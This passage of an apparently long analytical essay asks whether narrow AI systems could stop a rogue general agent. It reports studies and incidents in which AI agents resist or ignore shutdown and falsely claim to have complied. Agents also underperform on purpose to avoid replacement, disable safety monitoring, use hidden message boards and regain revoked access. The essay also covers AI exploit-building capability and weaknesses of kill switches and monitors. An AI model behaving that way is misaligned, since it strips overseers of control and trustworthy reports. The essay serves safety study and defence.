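The formula also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. Defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them, and many still seem to remain. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical disclosures known as "Black October" and an exponential rise in reported vulnerabilities, which Lambert expects to take a long time to level off. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but warn that attackers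 could benefit more at first.

The formula also implies that a rogue agent might become hard to hack while the rest of society was still vulnerable. A defender has to find all the flaws in its own software, so the side with less software can finish sooner. A large company may run thousands of programs, while an agent could strip its machines down to the few it needs. The agent would still depend on complicated software written by other people, such as an operating system, so finding every flaw would be difficult even if it were very capable.

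### A general model that learned to hack

The Claude Mythos series is the clearest evidence against LeCun's premise. Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and that its skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

The model did have help from its scaffold, the software and instructions around a model, which gave it a program's source code and an isolated computer to run it on. The researchers asked it in a short prompt to find a security flaw. To keep copies of the model from finding the same flaws, they told each one to concentrate on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. People did not normally intervene after the first prompt.

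One test required turning flaws that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox into working exploits. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Another test covered about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and graded the damage on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 got no higher than the third level, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached the highest level, complete control of the program, on ten targets.

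These tests compare one general model with another, so they don't show how a specialised tool would have done. A flaw in the video software FFmpeg allows a more direct comparison. Researchers had tested FFmpeg heavily with fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of generated inputs to find any that crash it. Fuzzers are about as narrow as security tools can be. According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview found the flaw, which every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed since 2010.

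This example is enough to show that specialised tools are not always better than general models at hacking. It doesn't prove the reverse, because it is one selected flaw and the model relied on a specialised tool that detects memory errors to confirm its findings.

### Small models given the right code

Soon after the Mythos announcement, Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells AI security services, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much smaller models could reproduce many of Mythos's results. He gave eight models the function containing a flaw that Mythos Preview had found in the FreeBSD operating system, and all eight identified it. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

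Fort had already done an important part of the work by isolating the relevant function. He also told the models how it fitted into the larger system and that some of its input came from the network, whereas Mythos Preview had to decide where to look in a much larger body of code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar objection.

The small models were also bad at recognising safe code. After a reader raised the problem, Fort gave six of them the corrected version of the FreeBSD function, three times each. They wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 trials, and only one model was right every time.

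False alarms matter much more when a model searches a whole program. Suppose one function in 1,000 is flawed, and a model always detects the flaw but also flags two-thirds of the safe functions. It would raise about 666 false alarms for each real flaw it found. The false alarm rate would probably be lower in practice, since a recently corrected function looks more suspicious than most safe code. Even so, the model would need another system to check its reports.

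The models' results varied more on a subtler flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. Only one of the eight explained it fully, and that model used just 5.1 billion parameters at a time. Another small model classified the code as safe. But on a simple exercise in judging whether some Java code was vulnerable, several small models did better than many larger and more expensive ones. Fort concludes that hacking ability is "jagged", meaning a model can be excellent at one task and poor at a closely related one.

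He acknowledges that the experiments do not show small models discovering a flaw and building a complete attack by themselves. When he described the main practical obstacle to exploiting the FreeBSD flaw, none of the models proposed Mythos Preview's solution. Some suggested alternatives, but he did not test them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, also say that Anthropic's main concern was the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, more than its ability to find them.

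Fort responds that a well-designed system can supply what a small model lacks by choosing the code and checking the results. AISLE later reported recreating one of Mythos Preview's discoveries with a simple pipeline that received no hint about where to look. Small models may therefore be useful for searching large amounts of code cheaply. However, after finding a flaw, LeCun's specialist would also have to break into the agent's machine and stop the agent.

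### Models trained and systems built for security

Some models are much closer to Mythos in size and general ability but have had extra training in security. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, June 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Mythos 5, a later model in the series, on key benchmarks. OpenAI had just made GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and more permissive, so some of its advantage could come from refusing fewer tasks.

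Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model scored 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, ahead of Mythos 5's 83.8%, ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reported. It also scored 54.4%, more than double its predecessor's score, on ExploitBench, which tests more complex reasoning about real flaws.

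But CyberGym uses known flaws and normally gives the model a description of the one it has to trigger. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that this is different from finding a new flaw. Carlini and colleagues add that a model may remember a known flaw from its training. GLM-5.3 also did worse than Anthropic's flagship on other security tests, according to ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026).

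GLM-5.3 is not a narrow model either. It has the same 700-billion-parameter base as the general model GLM-5.2. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the extra training also improved its score on Z.ai's own coding benchmark by 50%. Its improvement in hacking shows that further training helps, but not that a model gets better at hacking by giving up other abilities.

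IBM's CyberPal 2.0 is a better example of a small specialist. Its models have 4 billion to 20 billion parameters, and they matched or beat leading general models on security benchmarks, according to AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*. The largest model ranked first and the smallest second at matching vulnerabilities and bug reports to the right type of underlying weakness. This classification task is useful to a security team but doesn't involve breaking into anything.

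AISLE's product is a purpose-built system that finds, checks and fixes flaws. Fort says it has found more than 180 externally confirmed flaws in over 30 projects, including all 12 fixed in one release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Fort reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that a University of California, Berkeley scoreboard ranks the company first in three of eight categories, ahead of every leading AI developer.

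These results are good evidence that a specialised system can compete with a frontier model in a simple scaffold. But AISLE's system is built partly from general models. It can use many language models, including Anthropic's, and contains expert knowledge about where to look and how to check a finding. Its record also covers a longer period than Mythos Preview's, and we cannot tell from public discoveries how much computing either side used.

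The AI Cyber Challenge produced systems of the same kind. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the competition for programs that find and fix software flaws without human help, and held the final in August 2025. The finalists combined commercial language models with fuzzers and other conventional tools. The contest did not test LeCun's premise, because the finalists competed against each other and not against a general model in a simple scaffold. But it did show that teams trying to build the best specialised system chose to include general models.

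### How far open models lag, and what hacking costs

A defender who wants to build a specialist without depending on a leading AI company can start with an open-weight model, which anyone, including a criminal, can download and retrain. Such models have stayed several months behind the best closed ones at hacking, even when their developers trained them for it.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in October 2026 for the research group Epoch AI. On an index that combines several hacking tests, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, so its narrow win on CyberGym was not typical.

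In July, the UK's AISI estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier in cyber capability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did about equally well on short tasks. On a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of 32 steps and then stalled. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so attacks on real networks would be harder.

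AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) shows that open models have kept improving. Mythos 5 was released in June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became available in November. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security, though neither model completed the hardest network.

Hacking skill has also tended to rise with general ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 matched a model from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in hacking. It was therefore somewhat better at hacking than at other things, but only by about two months of progress.

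The published costs cover very different jobs.

| Model | Job and starting point | Cost |
|---|---|---:|
| Mythos Preview | Search OpenBSD's source code 1,000 times | Under $20,000 for several dozen findings |
| Mythos Preview | Search FFmpeg's source code several hundred times | About $10,000 for several important findings |
| GLM-5.3 | Build Firefox exploits from published fixes | About $1,000 per release |
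| Opus 4.6 | Solve AISI tasks that GLM-5.2 also always solved | $15.17 per task |
| GLM-5.2 | Solve the same tasks as Opus 4.6 | $6.12 per task |
| Opus 4.5 | Solve AISI tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro also always solved | $12.50 per task |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Solve the same tasks as Opus 4.5 | $0.28 per task |

The OpenBSD search cost a few hundred dollars per finding, although many findings were less serious than the best one. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

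AISI's figures allow a fairer comparison because both models in each pair solved the same tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about one forty-fifth as much as Opus 4.5, so a defender with a fixed budget could run many more copies of it. The extra copies would help with a broad search for simple flaws, but much less with an attack that includes a step the cheaper model cannot complete at all.

More computation can also make the same model much better at hacking. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports tests of GPT-5.3 Codex by Lyptus Research. The model could handle tasks that would take a human expert about 3.1 hours when limited to two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when limited to ten million.

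LeCun's claim is about a specialist and a generalist with similar computing resources, but none of these comparisons gives both systems equal resources for training and for the attack itself. A specialist trained with as much computing as Mythos 5 might be better at hacking than Mythos 5. Its developers might still have to teach it most of the same general skills, since hacking requires reading unfamiliar code, making plans and recovering from mistakes.

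### What "narrow" means in practice

In hacking, the systems that come closest to doing what LeCun's specialist would need to do are large models with general abilities and a single assigned job, often with extra training and specialised tools. Small models can check code that someone else has selected, and Yin and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter attacker can write effective prompt injections, but none of the small models in the hacking comparisons carried out a complete attack.

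LeCun's premise therefore does not hold as a general rule in hacking. It holds only in a weaker form, which is that a general model usually becomes better at a particular job when developers give it practice, good tools and expert guidance. Defenders could prepare a model this way to attack a rogue agent, but the agent could use many of the same tools. If both sides had similar models and neither attack nor defence was easier, LeCun's argument about divided resources would still give an advantage to the side that could concentrate on the fight, but being narrower would not in itself give either side an advantage.

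Using a general model also removes much of the safety that Bengio saw in narrow systems, because the model keeps its broad understanding of the world whatever job it has. Giving it only one job does not ensure that it will do nothing else. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to stay inside a test.

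## When an agent resists, adapts or has copied itself

Russell argues that an agent has a reason to avoid shutdown, but this does not make the agent hard to stop. A general agent would defend itself against a narrow attacker only if it noticed the attack and stopping conflicted with its task. To succeed, it would also need a way to change what it reads or where it runs, and it would usually need to be more capable than the attacker. Current agents meet each of these conditions some of the time.

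### Noticing the attack

KataGo often rated its position as winning until one move before it lost the ring. A language-model agent can recognise an attack from a single sentence, but it also suspects attacks where there are none. In Biyani and colleagues' Terminal-Bench 2 tests with a signature check, agents called genuine stop requests suspicious in 38.6% of the cases where they failed to comply. Most of these responses came from Qwen 3.8 27B, and few of them used the check.

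The timing of a request affected whether an agent complied. Qwen failed to comply with 21.6% of requests that arrived in the first tenth of its recorded work but only 2.9% of those in the last tenth, largely because it found fewer of the later ones suspicious. DeepSeek V4 Pro's noncompliance rate instead rose from 1.6% to 6.1% on a set of programming tasks. The best time to interrupt an agent may therefore depend on the model.

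An agent that ignores a stop request may not report it. When Biyani and colleagues offered no signature check, the agent kept working without refusing or asking for a delay in 77% of the failures to stop. A defender would have to watch the agent's actions to learn that the signal had failed. That may be difficult, since ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes agents that weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

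### When stopping conflicts with the task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

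Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance. An instruction to allow shutdown cut it to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Also telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task lowered its rate to 67%. The rate fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over all other instructions.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with each version of the test run 1,000 times. The model counted as complying only if its next action would shut it down.

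| Version of the test | Complied at once |
|---|---:|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over all other orders | 100% |
| Same instruction, plus a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown request sent only after the model has finished its task | 100% |

In the 93% of runs outside the 7% figure, the model often tried to hand in its answers early or save its results before the shutdown, rather than sabotage it. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown.

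### Self-preservation or confusion about orders

The Google DeepMind team concluded that unclear orders explained the resistance better than a drive to survive did. The user had told the model both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop it from finishing them. When the model did not comply despite the advance instruction, its recorded reasoning was about completing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of those runs, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

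A commenter on the post objected that this is still the behaviour Russell's argument predicts. The commenter argued that the model recognises that avoiding shutdown would help it achieve its goal, and allows shutdown only because an explicit instruction takes priority. Developers, on this view, could not write such an instruction for every harmful action that could help a model achieve its goal. A reply defending the study distinguished an agent trying to finish its current job from one that has learned to preserve itself whatever its job is, and argued that the experiment gives no evidence of such learned self-preservation.

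Thorstad adds that the maths task involved no significant harm, that one study of one task cannot support broad conclusions, and that most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4. He suggests that the other twelve models' results might even be evidence against widespread resistance.

Why a rogue agent resists matters less to someone trying to stop it than who can remove the cause. The person who sets up an agent can tell it to put shutdown first, but an outsider cannot change its instructions, which may be to keep going at all costs.

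If agents resist mainly because their work is unfinished, though, an outsider could try to remove the conflict between stopping and finishing the task. Biyani and colleagues tested six stop requests in three settings, and the one saying that the requesting team had cancelled the task met the least resistance in every setting. In recorded sessions with real programmers, agents failed to comply with 0.3% of these requests, compared with 2.7% of plain orders to stop. Such a message would work only on an agent that believed it and cared what its users wanted.

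Resistance is less common when the task resembles ordinary work. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven computing tasks, such as saving a training run before an automatic cost control ended it. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, which in some tasks meant tampering with shutdown controls. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those runs.

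The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the researchers blocked the official procedure, leaving the forbidden shortcut as the only way to finish the task. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. This supports the view that agents resist mainly when they cannot finish a task any other way.

### Agents that decide their own fate

The maths experiment cannot separate an agent's concern for its task from its concern for itself, because shutdown stopped both the task and the agent. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes 142 scenarios that can. In each, a simulated person leaves an agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, hand its work to a replacement or report its own mistake. The researchers examine both the agent's statements and a log of its actions.

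Across 15 models and 6,944 runs, agents acted to protect themselves in 26.4% of cases. The rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 61% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The definition of self-preservation is broad enough to include protesting and then complying. It also includes handing the decision back to the person, which Haiku did in 43% of its cases and which could be reasonable. But in 70% of all self-preservation cases, the step the person needed never happened.

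Some agents seemed to act on their own behalf. In a short knowledge test, they gave wrong answers on purpose in 24% of runs when a high score would get them replaced and deleted, and in 5% when it would not. Others protected something other than themselves. A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes.

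Both explanations of shutdown resistance therefore have some support, and they call for different responses. Restricting an agent instead of permanently deleting it halved the share of runs in which self-preservation blocked the outcome, from 24% to 12%. Cases in which agents cited their own fate fell from 10% of runs to 3%, while cases in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. Containing an agent might thus provoke less resistance than destroying it. However, agents resisted most, in 69% of runs, when the decision was to give up access or computing power, which containment often requires.

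What an agent says is poor evidence that it has stopped. In 35% of the cases of self-preservation, the agent promised to take the necessary step but never did. In another 9%, it falsely claimed to have taken a step.

Newer models often suspect they are being tested. Zhang and colleagues saved the reasoning of three, and two of those suspected a test in almost every run. This suspicion makes rehearsals a poorer guide to a real emergency.

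### Changing what it reads or where it runs

An agent can sometimes avoid an attack without resisting it directly, for example by filtering incoming text, following an instruction to ignore stop signals, or moving its work to a machine the defender does not control.

UK AISI saw a model do something close to copying itself during a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. In its persistent attempts to cheat, the model ran code on a service outside the institute's systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

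An agent that moves some of its work to other computers still leaves its model on the original machines. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes tests in which researchers told agents to copy themselves, including the model, to another computer, where the copy could answer requests. The tests show that copying is possible, but they don't show that agents tend to do it unprompted. An agent that reaches its model over the internet would also have to steal the weights before it could copy the model. Without the weights, its copies would still depend on a company that could cut off their access.

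As far as OpenAI's published summary shows, the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not copy their weights, but they adapted quickly. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that they had been using a shared software store as an unauthorised message board. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which wiped the board. By 8 July, the day OpenAI finished this work, agents had found another way to leave messages and regained internet access. They did this without retraining, so an attack that depended on their old habits could have failed within a day.

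### An edge in capability

More capable models do not consistently resist more. Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest resistance rates in Zhang and colleagues' tests, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stopped almost every time in Biyani and colleagues' tests with a signature check. Developers can apparently make a model both more capable and more willing to stop.

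An agent's willingness to attack infrastructure may depend partly on software that it would leave behind if it escaped. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. The agents in the July incident ran without those protections.

Capability matters more once an agent resists. The July agents combined several previously unknown security flaws, shared their discoveries and divided up the work. A specialist can still beat a more capable target, as Yin and colleagues' small attacker did, but a resisting target could look for ways around it.

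### The arithmetic of copies

As an illustration, suppose an agent has 1,000 copies and a signal halts each with 98% probability, close to the best result in KILLBENCH. On average, 20 copies would keep running.

Those 20 may make more copies before the defender can try again. If *h* is the halt rate and the survivors multiply by *g* between rounds, the average number of copies changes from one round to the next by a factor of

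*g* × (1 − *h*).

The number falls only if this factor is below 1, which means *g* must be below 1/(1 − *h*). At a halt rate of 98%, the limit is 50. At 47%, the average for the learned signal in KILLBENCH, the limit is about 1.9. The table shows what happens if the survivors triple between rounds.

| Stage | Copies at a 98% halt rate | Copies at a 47% halt rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
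| After the first round | 20 | 530 |
| After tripling | 60 | 1,590 |
| After the second round | 1.2 | 843 |
| After tripling again | 3.6 | 2,528 |
| After the third round | 0.07 | 1,340 |

The limit on *g* also limits how long a defender can wait between rounds. If the copies double every six hours, a defender with a 98% halt rate can wait almost 34 hours and still reduce their number. With a 47% halt rate, the defender can wait about five and a half hours.

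The halt rate here must count every copy, including those the signal never reaches. If a defender can find only 60% of the copies in each round, even a signal that always works has a halt rate of 60%, and *g* must stay below 2.5. Finding more copies could then help more than improving the signal.

### Why identical copies fail together

The average of 20 survivors does not depend on whether the copies respond to the signal independently, but the likely outcome does. Identical copies have the same weights and instructions, so text that stops one will probably stop the others. In the extreme case, the signal has a 98% chance of stopping all 1,000 copies and a 2% chance of stopping none, which still averages 20 survivors. If the signal fails, repeating it achieves nothing, because the copies will ignore it again.

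Real copies would fall somewhere between this case and full independence. Language models choose their words partly at random. The copies might also be at different points in their work, and that made a large difference to how Qwen responded. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents refused to join an attack that others were carrying out, even though a single model was behind most of the activity.

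One resistant variant is enough to undo the advantage of attacking identical copies. Suppose the signal always stops 999 of 1,000 copies but never stops the last one. The first round removes 99.9% of them. If the survivor and its descendants triple in number between rounds and all inherit its resistance, there will be 729 copies after six intervals and 2,187 after seven, and the signal will stop none of them.

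The variant might have an extra line in its instructions or run on a different model, without being any cleverer than the other copies. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, planted stop requests that usually worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro never worked on Qwen. If each copy has a one-in-1,000 chance of carrying a difference that matters, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 copies has it. A defender should therefore prepare a second attack that works in a different way and use it before the survivors multiply.

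Copies could also help each other. A copy that survived might tell the others how it avoided the signal, much as the July agents shared what they learned. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models, a behavior the researchers call "peer preservation". Zhang and colleagues found that agents intervened directly in 70% of the cases where they resisted an order to shut down a related agent, such as another instance of the same model.

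Cooperation also creates a weakness. One of the July agents paused over an unauthorised action, then went ahead when another agent posted a message telling it to. A defender might be able to influence agents in the same way by posting a false message. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which would make agents less likely to talk each other into such actions, but also less likely to follow a defender's false message.

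### Off switches on known machines

An owner who still controls the machines can stop or restrict the agent without its cooperation, by ending the program that runs the model, revoking the passwords and keys that program uses, or cutting off its computing power. Perez points out that a model's refusal to shut down has no effect unless the program acts on it.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments show why it is better not to rely on the agent to act. When an agent had to carry out the necessary step itself, 82% of self-preservation attempts blocked the outcome, compared with fewer than half when the step would happen automatically unless the agent interfered. Agents could still cancel some of the scheduled steps, so a real off switch should be out of the agent's reach.

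In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* surveyed the systems companies were building. One was Agent Kill Switch from MuleSoft, which is part of Salesforce. It blocks an agent at the gateway between the agent and its language model, and MuleSoft says enforcement is "not left to the agent to honor". An operator can pause one session, freeze one type of agent or halt all agents.

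MuleSoft's product works only on agents the customer already knows about. *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* tells customers to register each agent and install the switch at every gateway they want to protect. An agent that reached a model by another route would escape the block. A person must also review a warning before the system quarantines an agent.

Revoking credentials can also take longer than expected. The identity-management company Okta says that its kill switch for AI agents is entirely manual and requires administrators to disable three separate components. Disabling them stops the agent from obtaining new access tokens, the digital passes that let it use other services. Tokens it already holds keep working until they expire or somebody revokes them.

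OpenAI told two members of Congress on 2 September that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities, The Next Web (2026) reported. For now, a monitoring system reads the models' reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A 30-minute response might be fast enough for an agent confined to OpenAI's machines, but if an agent's copies doubled in number every ten minutes, there would be eight times as many by then.

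The July incident suggests that noticing a problem with agents is harder than shutting them down. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on 8 July, but the agents soon regained access, and no alert led the company to them until 19 July. The company began stopping the test runs that day and later quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. By that time, agents had administrator access to one of its research clusters. With more time, they might have been able to interfere with the off switch.

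OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its own monitor on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, the monitor missed 20 of them every time and caught only eight in all ten tries. Stopping a process takes no intelligence, so a narrow AI system may be more useful for detecting a rogue agent than for halting it.

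None of these switches would stop an agent running on machines that nobody has identified. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid licence, so that an authority could shut down a chip by withholding its licence. The existing technology would need better protection against tampering, and governments would have to ensure that all cutting-edge chips included it. Licensing would not affect an agent that had spread to ordinary computers, so defenders would have to find it and stop it there.

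## Programs sent to remove other programs, from worms to hunter/killer AI

An agent running on thousands of strangers' computers would pose a problem that security teams know from worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another without anyone's help. Since the early 1970s, people have tried to remove unwanted programs by sending other programs after them. Some of these attempts went badly wrong, even though the targets couldn't think and were therefore easier to remove than a rogue agent would be.

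### Reaper and Welchia

In 1971 Bob Thomas, a programmer at the research company BBN, wrote an experimental program called Creeper. It moved between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and displayed a taunting message. His colleague Ray Tomlinson wrote a version that copied itself, and then wrote Reaper, which travelled the same network and deleted Creeper. This was easy because the ARPANET linked only a few dozen computers and Creeper did nothing to hide or defend itself.

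On 11 August 2003, a worm called Blaster began to spread through a flaw in Windows, and it infected more than 100,000 computers within a week. Another worm, Welchia, appeared on 18 August. It entered computers through the same flaw, tried to delete Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's fix for the flaw and restarted the machine without asking the owner.

Welchia caused the first serious shutdown of the Navy Marine Corps Intranet, a highly secure US military network, according to Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003). Captain Chris Christopher, the network's staff director, called the worm "an unintentional denial-of-service attack", meaning that it swamped the network with traffic. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* explains that each computer fetched the fix from Microsoft's website, and on a large network too many did so at once. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl*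 (2003) reported that web services on 50,000 Navy computers nearly stopped. The Navy had been testing the same fix and was due to install it that week.

Welchia also harmed organisations that Blaster had not. Nextgov reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs had coped well with Blaster but that its network could not handle Welchia. Welchia also got into Air Canada's network, according to OODA Loop, a security news service.

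Welchia probably achieved little against Blaster. Blaster's activity began to fall about eight hours after the outbreak, halved roughly every 12 hours, and levelled off before Welchia appeared. A year later, Blaster was still trying to spread from tens of thousands of local networks. In *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, a message to the Bugtraq security mailing list, Weaver (2003) wrote that the Navy's experience should be "the final nail in the coffin" for the idea of defensive worms.

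### Hajime against Mirai

Somebody tried again 13 years later, in 2016. That year criminals used Mirai, a worm that took over badly protected cameras, routers and similar devices, to launch some of the largest denial-of-service attacks on record. A rival worm called Hajime appeared in October. It broke into many of the same devices with the same default passwords, then blocked four of the network ports such worms use to get in. About every ten minutes it displayed a message from its anonymous author, who claimed to be "just a white hat, securing some systems".

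*Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, by Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, tracked Hajime for four months in 2018. Hajime ran on about 40,000 devices at a time until its author added a new way of breaking in, which more than doubled the number within two days. It peaked at 95,746 devices after another addition in May. Mirai had held 200,000 to 300,000 devices for much of 2016 before falling to about 100,000 in 2017, but nobody has established how much of that fall was due to Hajime. Hajime had launched no attacks when the study ended.

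Hajime's protection lasted only until the device restarted. Symantec's *Hajime worm battles Mirai for control of the Internet of Things* (2017) points out that the worm's changes existed only in temporary memory, so a restart restored the default password and reopened the ports. The next worm to find the device could then infect it. If 40,000 Hajime devices and 100,000 Mirai devices searched equally fast, for example, Hajime would find the device first only about 29% of the time.

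Herwig and colleagues found that a typical copy of Hajime lasted about five hours. They suspected restarts but could not confirm this. Copies in the United States disappeared sooner than those in India and Brazil, where home routers restart more often. In March 2018 Hajime's author added a way for it to survive restarts. This made the protection last longer, but it also gave a stranger more lasting control of other people's devices.

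Only Hajime's author could be sure what it would do next, because the author could open a command line on any infected device and add new functions at any time. Symantec also found that the author had fixed bugs that researchers described in a public report and had changed the program so that their detection methods no longer worked. The infected devices passed files to one another over a peer-to-peer network, so authorities had no central server to seize.

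A safer counter-program could copy one feature of Hajime, which accepted only messages signed with its author's secret key, so a rival could not simply order it to stop. But each copy checked for new instructions once a day, at midnight, so an order to withdraw could have taken up to a day to reach devices that were online, and Welchia did much of its damage in less time than that.

### Removals through the malware's own channels

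Police have removed malware from many computers with far less disruption, by taking over the channel through which its owners controlled it.

In January 2021 police forces from eight countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a program that criminals used to break into computers and install other malware. The US Justice Department estimated that Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million computers in less than ten months. Infected computers regularly checked the servers for updates, so the police replaced the next update with their own file. The file cut the computers' connection to the criminals, and on 25 April it uninstalled Emotet. It did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed. That November, criminals rebuilt Emotet using another network of infected computers.

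The removal of PlugX, a spying program, was simpler still because its makers had included a command that made it delete itself. The Justice Department said that hackers working for China had used the version removed here. The French security company Sekoia had gained control of an internet address that infected computers contacted for orders, and by January 2025 the FBI had used the delete command to clean about 4,258 computers in the United States under nine court warrants. The FBI first tested that the command would not affect anything else on the computer. However, this version of PlugX also spread on USB drives, so an uncleaned drive could infect a computer again.

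Neither operation needed a new security flaw or a program that spread by itself. The malware already ran commands from whoever controlled its server, and infected computers contacted that server, so the police did not have to search healthy ones. Suppose a program has to enter 10 million computers to clear an agent from 10,000 of them, and it crashes one in every 1,000 it enters. It would crash about 10,000 computers, or one for every infected machine. If the infected computers contacted a server as they did in these operations, the program would enter only those and crash about ten.

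An escaped agent might have no such channel, because it would not need orders from a distant owner. Copies that did communicate could check one another's signatures. The agents in the July incident were more trusting, but defenders could not assume that other agents would be.

A developer could build in a channel beforehand. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that Representative Ted Lieu co-introduced in the US Congress, would require technology companies to embed kill switches in their AI systems. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues against the idea. A built-in switch would help against an escaped copy only if the switch were part of the model itself.

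### Digital vermin

If there is no channel to take over, defenders are left with something closer to Welchia. Vermeer's RAND paper examines two AI versions of this approach. It assumes the worst case, in which a rogue AI is spreading worldwide and threatens human well-being or the survival of government. It considers only responses with global reach that the United States might manage alone and at short notice, which excludes measures such as cutting power to a particular data centre.

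Vermeer calls both versions "tool AI", meaning narrow models whose ability to act independently has been removed or restricted. They are the closest thing in the literature to a design for LeCun's specialist, though Vermeer describes only what they would have to do, not how to build them.

The first is "digital vermin", an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist. These would be simple programs that multiply, adapt to new kinds of computer and use up processing power on pointless calculations, so that the rogue AI has less. Vermeer compares them to malware that secretly uses other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. They would need:

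- enough hacking skill to get into new systems, stay there and run programs
- the ability to modify themselves, so they can colonise unfamiliar systems and compete with the rogue AI
- ideally, a kill switch that lets people remove them afterwards.

Vermin would degrade the rogue AI without halting it. In the model of divided resources, they would shrink the target's total resources and might force it to devote more of the remainder to defence. But they would also take processing power from everything else on the computer. If vermin used 80% of a hospital server's capacity, the rogue AI and the hospital's own software would share the remaining 20%. Vermin would deliberately cause the sort of harm that Welchia caused by accident.

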